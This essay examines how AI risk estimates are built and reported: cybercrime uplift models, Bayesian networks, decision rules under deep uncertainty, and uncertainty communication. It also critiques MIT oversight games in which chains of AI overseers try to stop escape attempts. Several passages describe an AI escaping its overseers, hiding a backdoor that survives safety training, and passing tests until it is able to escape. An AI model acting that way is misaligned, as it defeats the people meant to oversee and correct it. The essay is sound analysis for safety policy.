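To succeed, an attacker has to complete every step in a chain, such as getting into a network, gaining more privileges and encrypting files, so small improvements at each step compound. With ten steps that each succeed 74 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time. If AI raised each step's success rate to 80 per cent, the attack would succeed 11 per cent of the time.

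Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world where attackers get no real help from AI, using crime reports, case studies and advice from security experts. To estimate how the factors would change as AI improved, they measured AI capability with two collections of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, arranged by difficulty. They asked experts to imagine that attackers had an AI system able to solve a particular task and everything easier, then estimate each factor again.

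This is the weakest step in the calculation. No data connect success at these tasks with success at real crime, so the SaferAI experts had to guess the relationship. The MIT researchers at least measured how scores in their games rose with general ability.

Nine security experts made these guesses for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates in each round, and the process took weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

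A computer combined the answers by repeatedly picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplying the values. Keeping each expert's answers together avoids a problem in Bates's main estimate of AI risk, which mixed optimists' and pessimists' answers step by step.

The AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by governments. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the decrease may partly be an artefact, because their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI estimates. Cutting off a long tail of very large losses lowers the average even if nothing else changes.

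### How the spread grows with capability

In almost every scenario, the range of possible losses widened as the assumed AI became more capable. The human experts had some experience of what current systems could do for criminals, but no experience with systems that could solve every task in both collections. They disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and this disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. Their disagreement about probabilities did not grow, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent.

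The human experts' average estimate of total loss was above the middle half of their own distribution. A few very large estimates can have this effect. If eight experts expect a loss of $50 million and one expects $2 billion, the average is $267 million, more than five times what most of them expect. Whether to trust that average depends on whether the ninth expert knows something the others don't.

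The simulated experts' uncertainty did not grow in the same way. On the one scenario that both groups estimated, their probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Such errors compound, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70 per cent too low, the total would be too low by a factor of about 37. Nobody knows whether the humans or the simulated experts are closer to the truth, but the choice between them can change the estimated increase in risk more than tenfold.

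Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and recommend the models for relative comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. Even these comparisons could be skewed if simulated experts underestimate quantities but not probabilities. The models would then understate the danger of scenarios in which AI mainly leads to more attacks, compared with those in which it mainly makes attacks more successful. The models also leave out any improvement in defences and assume that criminals can get round an AI system's safeguards, both of which raise the estimates.

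Cybercrime is a relatively easy case for this method because thousands of real attacks provide starting data and the attackers' motives are familiar. A similar model of an AI system escaping its overseers would have no record of past escapes from which to estimate the starting values.

### Bayesian networks and shared causes

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares SaferAI's approach with one that Jackson and other researchers had proposed earlier. Both use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams where each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. SaferAI's networks follow the steps of particular attacks. The other proposal would use a broader network, including defences, to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set limit. Crossing that limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

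A network can represent a shared cause directly. In the pump example, flooding would be one variable with a link to each pump. If one pump were known to have failed, the estimated chance that the other had failed too would rise from 1 per cent to 11 per cent.

Bayesian networks require a large number of probability estimates. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 estimates, one for each combination of their values. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

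### Independence, validation and use

Jackson and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop with 22 experts. They report that most current AI risk models treat their uncertain inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, will probably also be good at hiding it. But modelling these links is hard because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten.

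The assumption can change the average as well as the spread. Suppose each of the four factors in the cybercrime formula is equally likely to be half or double its central estimate. The average loss is 2.4 times the central figure if the errors are independent, and 8 times if all four factors are always half or double together.

Validation is an even bigger problem, because the disasters that these models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For instance, researchers could run a randomised trial to measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, then compare the result with the experts' estimate. Modellers can also check whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the estimates. A stable ranking shows that the model does not depend too much on which experts were chosen, though they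 could all be wrong in the same way. Using AI systems to simulate experts adds a risk of circularity, because the system making the estimates is the same kind as the one being assessed.

The workshop participants expected different decisions to need different models. Checking a system against a risk threshold requires a cautious upper estimate, while a rough estimate may be enough for ranking safeguards. Many existing models cover only a few of the ways that AI could cause harm, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that the models' risk totals may be lower bounds. A sound lower bound above the threshold would show that a system is too dangerous, but one below it would not show that the system is safe.

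Carpenter has proposed pricing hypothetical AI disasters as insurers price terrorism, which is another way to estimate the risk of events with little history. Terrorism is a closer comparison than reactor accidents in one respect, because terrorists, unlike reactor pumps, adapt to defences. Suppose an insurer covers a $10 billion loss that it thinks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. It needs to charge at least $10 million a year. If the true chance is 1 in 100, it should charge ten times as much, or it will lose money in the long run.

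That gives insurers, unlike most forecasters, a reason to be careful. But it would not make the price accurate, since ten years without a disaster would be likely under either probability (a 99 per cent or 90 per cent chance). The incentive also disappears for disasters so large that the insurer could not pay the claims.

### What current rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, already calls on developers of the most advanced models to do risk modelling and risk estimation. They are supposed to use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that the Code does not define these and that researchers have not agreed on them.

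California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments and safety measures. Its definition of a catastrophe includes events that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and to report serious safety incidents.

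The California figures specify the size of a disaster but set no acceptable probability for one. As Jackson and colleagues describe them, neither the Code nor the two state laws contains a benchmark like the NRC's 1 in 10,000 per year. Developers therefore have to assess the risk without an official limit to compare it with. Omitting a limit may be sensible while estimates can differ more than tenfold depending on who supplies the guesses, but it leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

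Some companies have set their own thresholds, which need not depend on a calculated probability. Suppose a company promised extra safeguards once it either observed AI accelerating its research or expected it to. The company could then have to add the safeguards early because of an uncertain forecast, but once it had observed the acceleration, it would have to add them even if a forecast was reassuring.

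## Working out how much a model's number should change a decision

In 1979 the NRC told its staff that they could use the reactor study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. A simplified model deliberately leaves things out, so everyone knows from the start that it is not strictly true. The philosopher Wendy Parker therefore thinks scientists should judge all models as the NRC judged this one, by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose (*Model Evaluation*, 2020).

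### Whether a model is good enough for the job

A model's adequacy depends on how well it matches its subject and on who uses it, how, and in what circumstances. An accurate equation can still fail to explain anything to people who find it too complicated. Parker also distinguishes between a model that gives the right answer once, perhaps by luck, and one that is very likely to give it whenever people use the model in the same way. A regulator who applies a risk threshold to many AI systems needs the second kind of model.

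Climate scientists already weight models according to what they are used to estimate. They gave some recent climate models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables, according to the conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*

How much the estimates from the MIT oversight games should change a decision differs between the three policy uses. Setting a threshold requires the actual failure rate, but researchers can only test the estimate indirectly. Parker gives the example of a model of how radioactive material would spread from a local reactor. Rather than wait for an accident, scientists test the model against the spread of other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, a good result only weakly supports the model's predictions for the reactor. Similarly, success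 at predicting Mafia games would only weakly support a claim about a company's AI monitors.

The games are more useful for ranking options, although the paper's comparison of slopes is more reliable than its advice on chain length. The model is already good enough for deciding what to measure next, because it shows which missing measurements would change the result most.

When it is unclear whether a model is adequate for one purpose, Parker suggests looking for a less demanding purpose, such as showing that something could happen. The MIT games show that a chain of weak overseers could plausibly fail more often than it succeeds. That is a good reason to demand evidence from a company that plans to rely on such a chain, even if nobody believes the 90.6 per cent estimate.

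### Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

An official may still need a single probability, and then has to combine the model's figure with doubts about the model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a rule for this. A calculation shows how likely a catastrophe is if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the total risk is

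P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is unsound (the fallback) times the chance that it is unsound. The table applies this rule to an alarming estimate, such as Tegmark's 90 per cent, and to a very reassuring one.

| Model's estimate | Chance that the argument is sound | Fallback | Total risk |
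|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 13.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 30% | 36% |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |

Someone who gives the 90 per cent estimate only a 10 per cent chance of being based on a sound argument should still raise their own estimate, from a fallback of 5 per cent to 13.5 per cent, or from a fallback of 30 per cent to 36 per cent. But the difference between the two results comes entirely from the fallback, which did not come from the model.

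In the last row, the argument is almost certainly sound, but the total risk is still 100,000 times the model's estimate. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong. To get the total down to about one in a million with the same fallback, we would need to be 99.99 per cent sure of the argument. We can use a moderate estimate with much less confidence in the model. If a model gives 10 per cent and we are 99 per cent sure of it, the total with the same fallback is 9.9 per cent.

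This is why relying on a very reassuring number requires more trust in the model than relying on a moderately alarming one. Ord and colleagues point out that the same applies to predictions of near-certain doom. For example, the control half-life formula gives a 1 in 10 billion chance of keeping control through ten occasions if each carries a 90 per cent risk of losing it. If there is a 1 per cent chance that this reasoning is wrong, and a 10 per cent chance of keeping control if it is, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,000.

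Careful scientific work is flawed often enough for this to matter. In 1954, bomb designers at Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

Tegmark helped find a flaw of this kind. A safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. In 2005 he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet that has survived, even if most planets have not. Their corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion a year, but the collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed the flaw.

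One physicist spoke of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that the chance of such a low estimate being wrong is much larger than the estimate itself.

Retraction rates can be used to roughly estimate the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat retractions as a lower bound on the number of flawed papers, since many are never retracted.

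The fallback is harder to choose because it has to come from something other than the model, such as past cases, a different method or expert judgement. The 5 to 30 per cent in the table is only an illustration. An expert who has read the MIT paper might set a higher fallback because of it, and the rule would then count the same evidence twice.

A second safety argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, and either would be enough to show that the risk is negligible. If their flaws are independent, both fail only 1 time in 10,000. If the risk is 1 per cent when both fail, that possibility adds one in a million to the overall risk, compared with 1 in 10,000 if there were only one argument. The physicists who assessed the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider similarly argued that any black holes would evaporate,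 and then worked out what would happen if they didn't.

This rule doesn't forbid everyday acts like dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove they won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This argument works for pencils because nobody knows of a mechanism by which either choice could cause a disaster. But people have proposed mechanisms by which releasing an AI system could cause one, and others by which banning a system could, so officials have to compare the two risks.

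### When agreement between models counts as evidence

If several models give the same answer, that may be a reason to trust it. The biologist Richard Levins made the classic case for this in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He recommended studying a problem with several models that share a central assumption but simplify everything else differently. A result that appears in all of them probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

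He used three models to study how species adapt to an unpredictable environment. One had two distinct habitats, another had a continuous range of conditions, and the third added simple genetics. All three supported the conclusion that unpredictability leads species to use a wider range of conditions.

His second example shows how agreement can mislead. Two models implied that species capable of faster growth would have smaller average populations. But in both, the growth rate also controlled how fast a population crashed when it became too large, which nobody had intended it to measure. The result can reverse if predators also remove a fixed share of the population:

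dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px

Here x is the population, r is its growth rate, K is the number the environment can support and p is the rate at which predators remove animals. The population settles at K(1 − p/r). With K at 100 and p at 0.1, it settles at 50 if r is 0.2 and at 80 if r is 0.5, so the faster-growing species has the larger population.

Many philosophers think climate models have too much in common for their agreement to be strong evidence. *When Climate Models Agree* (2022) concludes that agreement among today's models does not by itself justify much more confidence in their predictions. In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier disagrees about the reason, arguing that similar models can still provide extra evidence as long as they would be less likely to agree on a false answer than on a true one.

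The more one model copies another, the less their agreement adds. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and yes and no seem equally likely beforehand. If one model answers yes, there is a 70 per cent chance that it is right. If both answer yes and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 84 per cent. If the second model copies the first model's answer half the time, the chance is 75 per cent, and if it always copies, the chance stays at 70 per cent.

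Dethier thinks agreement among models fails for a different reason when scientists need to choose between overlapping ranges. If every model puts some quantity between 2 and 4, every model also puts it between 1 and 5, so scientists cannot tell from the agreement alone which range to use.

Both problems affect the MIT results. At a 400-point gap, all four games give a failure rate above 48 per cent, but they use largely the same language models, the same straight-line method and the same formula for multiplying the steps. Their agreement is some evidence that the choice of game doesn't explain the high failure rates, but it isn't evidence that the shared method is right. It also doesn't show whether the true rate is nearer 50 or 90 per cent.

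Evidence from a different method would add more. Canale found that a hidden backdoor survived ordinary safety training in four of five models, and this result did not depend on Elo scores or straight lines. It supports the weaker conclusion that an overseer can approve a stronger system that has a hidden fault, but it is little help in estimating how often a whole chain would fail.

Two models may also rank safeguards in the same order while giving very different figures for expected damage, as in a hypothetical case from Jackson and colleagues. That ranking may be all an official needs to choose between the safeguards, provided it does not come from a mistake the models share.

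### A cheap testing rule and an expensive ban

How far the disputed number matters depends on what the government might do with it. Suppose it can require safety tests before companies release powerful AI systems, or ban those systems. Losing control would cost $1 trillion. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A policy is worth its cost if

risk × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

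| | Share of the risk removed | Cost | Lowest risk at which it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rule | 10% | $100 million | 0.1% |
| Ban | 50% | $100 billion | 20% |

This is an expected value calculation, which weights each outcome by its probability. The next table combines a 90 per cent estimate with each of four fallbacks, assuming the estimate has a 10 per cent chance of resting on a sound argument.

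| Risk without the model (fallback) | Risk with the model | Testing rule worth its cost? | Ban worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | Yes | No |
| 12% | 19.8% | Yes | No |
| 15% | 22.5% | Yes | Yes, but only because of the model |
| 30% | 36% | Yes | Yes, with or without the model |

The testing rule passes in every row, and would pass even if the government ignored the model. Someone who put the risk at Ball's 0.01 per cent would still support the rule if they allowed a 2 per cent chance that the true risk was 5 per cent.

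The model changes the decision about the ban only if the fallback is between about 12 and 20 per cent. Below that range, the ban fails unless people trust the model more. With a fallback of 5 per cent, they would have to give the model's argument roughly an 18 per cent chance of being sound. If two officials disagree about Tegmark's number, the reason may therefore be that they trust the model to different degrees or held different beliefs before they saw it.

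The ban is better than doing nothing at any risk above 20 per cent. But if the government can choose only one policy, the ban is better than the testing rule only when the risk is above about 25 per cent, so testing alone would be the better choice in the third row.

The size of the loss matters as much as the probability. If losing control would cost $10 trillion instead, the ban would be worth its cost at a risk of only 2 per cent, and so would be worth it in every row. People who expect human extinction would put the loss far higher, which is one reason they can support strict rules without believing disaster is likely.

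### Choosing when nobody agrees on the probabilities

Calculating an expected value requires a probability for every outcome, and people who cannot agree on those probabilities may not accept the result. A tiny probability of an enormous loss can also outweigh everything else in the calculation. Some economists and policy analysts therefore recommend other decision rules under deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes.

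One approach is ambiguity aversion, which means preferring a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. For example, an ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on drawing red from a bag of 50 red and 50 black balls than from a bag of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. In policy, this usually means giving more weight to the models in which the chosen policy turns out worst.

In a working draft, *Using CMIP6 temperature emulators for optimal climate policy under model uncertainty*, Römer, Huang and Römer (2025) show how much such choices can matter. They put approximations of 31 climate models into an economic model based on DICE. Depending on which climate model they used on its own, the best date for cutting industrial carbon dioxide emissions to zero ranged from 2050 to 2120.

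A planner who gave all 31 models equal weight and maximised expected welfare would make full cuts by 2075, although only 30 per cent of the models supported this on their own. Cutting too little in a hot world does more harm than cutting too much in a cool one, so the planner's choice is closer to what the hotter models support. With the strongest aversion to uncertainty that Römer and colleagues tested, the planner would make full cuts by 2060.

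Giving more weight to models that matched past temperatures reduced the recommended cuts, because it reduced the influence of the hottest models. It also made aversion to uncertainty matter much less, except at the strongest setting. Römer and colleagues still defend keeping models that match the past poorly, because the climate varies chaotically and the recorded temperatures are only one of the paths it could have taken.

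Their study also illustrates a weakness of ambiguity aversion: someone has to choose how strong it should be. Römer and colleagues know of no well-founded estimate, and think it is unclear whether the choice should be based on ethics or on people's actual behaviour. Their main results also use a single damage function for all 31 climate models, so the range of dates doesn't reflect uncertainty about how much harm severe warming would do.

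Cai describes two other rules that need no probabilities. The max-min rule picks the policy with the best worst case, though he thinks it is often too conservative. The min-max regret rule compares each policy with the best choice in each possible future, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. The table applies both rules to the invented choice between testing and a ban, using only the lowest and highest plausible risks.

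| Rule | Risk is 1% or 36% | Risk is 1% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, both equally likely | Testing | Ban |
| Max-min | Ban | Ban |
| Min-max regret | Testing | Ban |

With risks of 1 and 36 per cent, the government's maximum regret is $44 billion if it chooses testing and $96 billion if it chooses the ban. If the higher risk is 90 per cent instead of 36, the maximum regret for testing rises to $260 billion, so the ban has the lower maximum regret. The government can use the regret rule without assigning a probability to the 90 per cent estimate, but someone still has to decide whether to include that estimate.

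In robust decision making, analysts test policies against many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. They also favour policies that can change as evidence arrives. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), US officials have used this method with seven states to manage the Colorado River, and Costa Rica has used it to evaluate its climate commitments. Dutch planners have planned flood protection with a related method that maps out a sequence of possible policies.

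A government could treat AI the same way by starting with the testing rule and stating in advance which test results would lead to stricter limits. The main objection is that this relies on useful warnings. Engineers can raise a dike as the sea rises, but an AI system might pass every test until it was capable enough to escape. Analysts must still choose which futures to examine and what counts as doing reasonably well.

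### Precaution and the cost of a mistaken ban

Supporters of precaution argue that a large enough possible disaster justifies action even when its probability is low and disputed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Like people who warn about AI, those engineers had no large statistical trials to prove their case. Because doing nothing is also a choice, officials often have to use rough expert judgements.

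The usual objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a tiny probability of a huge disaster is enough to justify action, anyone can demand almost anything by describing a bad enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. This answers the objection only if some evidence supports those probabilities, since someone inventing a threat could just as easily invent a 10 per cent probability. In the invented example, a 10 per cent risk would in any case justify testing but not a ban.

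A mistaken ban could also do harm by delaying medical treatments and other benefits, and ending the ban would not undo the deaths of people who had been waiting for a treatment. It might also move development to less careful companies or countries. If the ban removed only a fifth of the risk instead of half, it would do more good than harm only if the risk were above 50 per cent. If it increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to do, a higher estimate of the danger would make the ban look worse.

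Supporters of precaution can fairly answer that a government can repeal a ban, but no one can undo a permanent loss of control. This is a strong argument for a short pause when a dangerous system may be close, because a short pause does less harm than a lasting ban and gives researchers time to learn more. The argument is weaker for a ban with no end date or no plan for finding out whether it is still needed.

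Better evidence could be very valuable in either case. Suppose the risk in the invented example is equally likely to be 5 or 36 per cent. If the government must choose now, testing has the higher expected net benefit, at about $20 billion. If it could first find out which figure was correct, it would choose testing at 5 per cent and the ban at 36 per cent, and the expected net benefit would rise to about $42 billion. The government could therefore justify spending up to $22 billion on an experiment that settled the question, provided the result came before any disaster occurred. An experiment on how much of the risk a ban would remove could be just as valuable.

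## How to report an estimate from a simplified model

Officials can allow for the chance that a model is wrong only if the published estimate comes with a description of how well supported it is. A percentage alone isn't enough, because a figure based on decades of accident records looks the same as one from an untested equation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, addresses this problem with two separate scales.

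### Likelihood and confidence

One scale is for the probability of an outcome. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define seven terms:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
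| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale, confidence, runs from very low to very high and describes how well supported a finding is. Authors base it on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far experts agree. Several independent lines of good evidence count for more than repeated evidence of the same kind.

Suppose the only model of a poorly understood ice sheet gives a 70 per cent chance that it will shrink by a certain amount. The outcome is "likely" according to the model, but confidence is low if experts dispute how the ice behaves. Low confidence means that 70 per cent is the best available figure but new research could easily change it. It doesn't mean that the ice sheet will probably stay as it is.

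The IPCC tries to avoid such combinations. Under the guidance, authors should normally give a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high, and then they need not mention confidence. Readers can therefore assume that "likely" on its own has strong support, and authors with weaker support have to say so. The IPCC did this in its latest full assessment for sea-level projections that had only medium confidence, according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*.

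Even IPCC authors have trouble keeping confidence and likelihood separate. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts working on IPCC reports. The experts gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it was paired with medium confidence than with high confidence, although the guidance defines the term identically at both levels. *Confident, likely, or both* notes earlier criticism that authors had applied the system inconsistently.

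On the IPCC's likelihood scale, failure at a 400-point gap would be "very likely" in the MIT paper's Wargames and "about as likely as not" in Debate. But when the underlying process is poorly known or hard to measure, Mastrandrea and colleagues advise describing the evidence and explaining what the result depends on, without assigning even a confidence level. Oversight by a real chain of AIs is such a process, so "limited evidence" would fit the IPCC's rules better than any of the seven likelihood terms.

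### How readers understand the words

Most readers don't interpret these terms as the IPCC intends. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Respondents read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. In the Australian and British samples, only 26 per cent of the estimates fell within the official ranges.

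One sentence said heatwaves were "very likely" to become more frequent, meaning a probability of at least 90 per cent. Most people took it to mean around 70 per cent, according to Budescu's university, Fordham. Readers told that oversight is "very likely" to fail in Wargames might also underestimate the probability.

Printing the numerical range beside the term helped readers in all the samples, and it doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Budescu recommends always giving the range. He also recommends redefining the terms to match ordinary usage, which raised the share of matching estimates to about 40 per cent in the Australian and British samples.

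Negative terms such as "unlikely" can also make an estimate sound disputed. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, both "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" suggested a probability of around 20 per cent, but 48 per cent of participants thought a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22 per cent for "a small possibility". In another, a numerical range of 10–33 per cent also suggested more agreement among scientists than "unlikely" did. "Oversight is unlikely to succeed" could therefore sound like one side of an argument, while "oversight has about a 10 per cent chance of success" probably would not.

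### Unwarranted certainty

Numbers are less ambiguous than words, but they can make a result look more certain than it is. The economist Charles Manski calls this "incredible certitude". One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which predicts how proposed laws will affect the federal budget. In 2010 it estimated that President Obama's health care reforms would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. Nobody could know the effects of such a complicated law that precisely, but Congress treats these estimates as settled in debate.

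Manski also criticises "wishful extrapolation", in which analysts assume without good reason that a finding from one setting holds in another. The straight lines in the MIT calculation are open to this criticism where they extend beyond the range of models tested.

His remedy is to start with the range of answers the weakest assumptions allow, then show how each stronger assumption narrows it. In the earlier two-step chain, the success rate could be anywhere from 52 to 76 per cent, and assuming the steps are independent narrows this to 58 per cent. A reader who doubts that assumption can go back to the wider range.

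In 2020, during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues published a manifesto in Nature, "Five ways to ensure that models serve society". They asked modellers to:

- test how much the results depend on uncertain assumptions
- resist adding complexity that makes a model look more accurate than it is
- be open about how their own interests and choices shape the results
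- consider the harm that a misleading number can do
- admit what they do not know

Saltelli and colleagues also hold politicians responsible, because a politician can use a model to avoid accountability for a decision. The MIT games are simple enough that anyone can follow the equations, but their assumptions are less well tested. Engels and colleagues give no success rates for the four games under the assumption that scores level off or that steps fail together.

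### Whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust

Analysts sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

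| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to trust in the number or in its source, while the verbal statement reduced both. Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and had almost no effect on trust in the source. A verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations.

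The researchers also ran a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others read that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. These readers had chosen to take part and already trusted the statisticians, so other audiences might react differently.

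*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found similar results with Covid-19 statistics. Among 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to a hospitalisation rate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7 and did not significantly affect trust in the source. A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, included a projection of 591 deaths a day in the coming week. Adding the range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly reduce trust.

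The two papers share several authors, so this is not an independent replication, and other results are less reassuring. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. In older research reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49 per cent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence, so a small average effect can include opposite reactions.

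None of this research tested the main doubts about the MIT estimate, which are about whether its equations are right. A warning that "the lines may not stay straight" is closer to the vague statements that reduced trust than to a range. Researchers could turn the warning into a range by recalculating the result with lines that level off and publishing both figures.

Anyone reporting an estimate should also point out when its range is wide. In one of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, making the range half or twice as wide did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. Readers may not notice that a "9 to 52 per cent" chance of success runs from almost certain failure to slightly better than even odds.

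### When qualifications bury a warning

Too many qualifications can also do harm. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* warns that politicians can emphasise uncertainty to delay action or discredit scientists whose findings they dislike. A minister who does not want to regulate AI could quote the MIT paper's limitations section and ignore its results.

Wording can unintentionally weaken a warning. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which people were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". In their own study, though, such differences in phrasing did not affect how concerned people were about 3 °C of warming.

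A report can keep a poorly supported warning visible by labelling its confidence level, as the IPCC did in its sea-level projections. The panel's main charts and tables showed the likely range alongside higher, low-confidence projections that included the rapid collapse of ice sheets, so coastal planners could check whether their defences would be adequate. A report on AI oversight could likewise keep the finding that chains of overseers may fail more often than they succeed, label it as poorly supported, and recommend a test that would settle the matter.

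A qualification is most useful when it includes its likely effect on the result. From "If stronger models do not get better at hiding backdoors, the 10 per cent success rate for Backdoor Code is probably too low", an official can learn which way the estimate would be wrong and what evidence would show it. An official cannot act on "The games are simplified", which applies to every game.

### Six things to report

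Most misunderstandings in earlier debates came from leaving out one of six pieces of information about an estimate. People quoted Tegmark's 90 per cent figure without its condition that AI stays unregulated, and they judged *Report 9* as a forecast although its worst case assumed that nobody responded to the virus. DICE's damage function was safer to use because its makers stated the temperatures it covered. The table applies a standard that requires all six to the Wargames result.

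| What to report | The Wargames success rate of 9.4% |
|---|---|
| Event and period | Overseers win every step of one chain of role-played escape attempts, with a language model as judge. The rate is per chain, not per year. |
| Conditions | The final system is 400 rating points above the first overseer, the chain has the best possible length, the steps are independent, and each defeated system becomes a trustworthy overseer. |
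| Range of the data | The models tested were at most 274 points apart, and they played only single steps. |
| Results under other structures | The same method gives 10.0%, 13.5% and 51.7% in the other games. There is no Wargames figure for scores that level off or steps that depend on one another. |
| What researchers have validated | The general shape of the skill curve, in a simple counting game. They have not tested a whole chain. |
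| Decision it is fit for | Choosing what to test next and asking companies for evidence, but not setting a risk threshold. |

The claim "oversight succeeds 9.4% of the time" includes none of this. The MIT results support a longer statement:

> According to a simplified model, a chain of AI overseers would stop a system 400 rating points stronger than the first overseer in about 1 in 10 role-played escape attempts. This estimate assumes that trends among AI systems up to 274 points apart continue in a straight line, that the steps are independent, and that each defeated system becomes a trustworthy overseer. The same method gives success rates of 10 to 52 per cent in three other games. The researchers tested only single steps, so these figures justify more realistic tests but do not measure the risk of losing control.

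The new version rounds 9.4 per cent to 1 in 10, because the decimal place suggests a precision that the method does not have.

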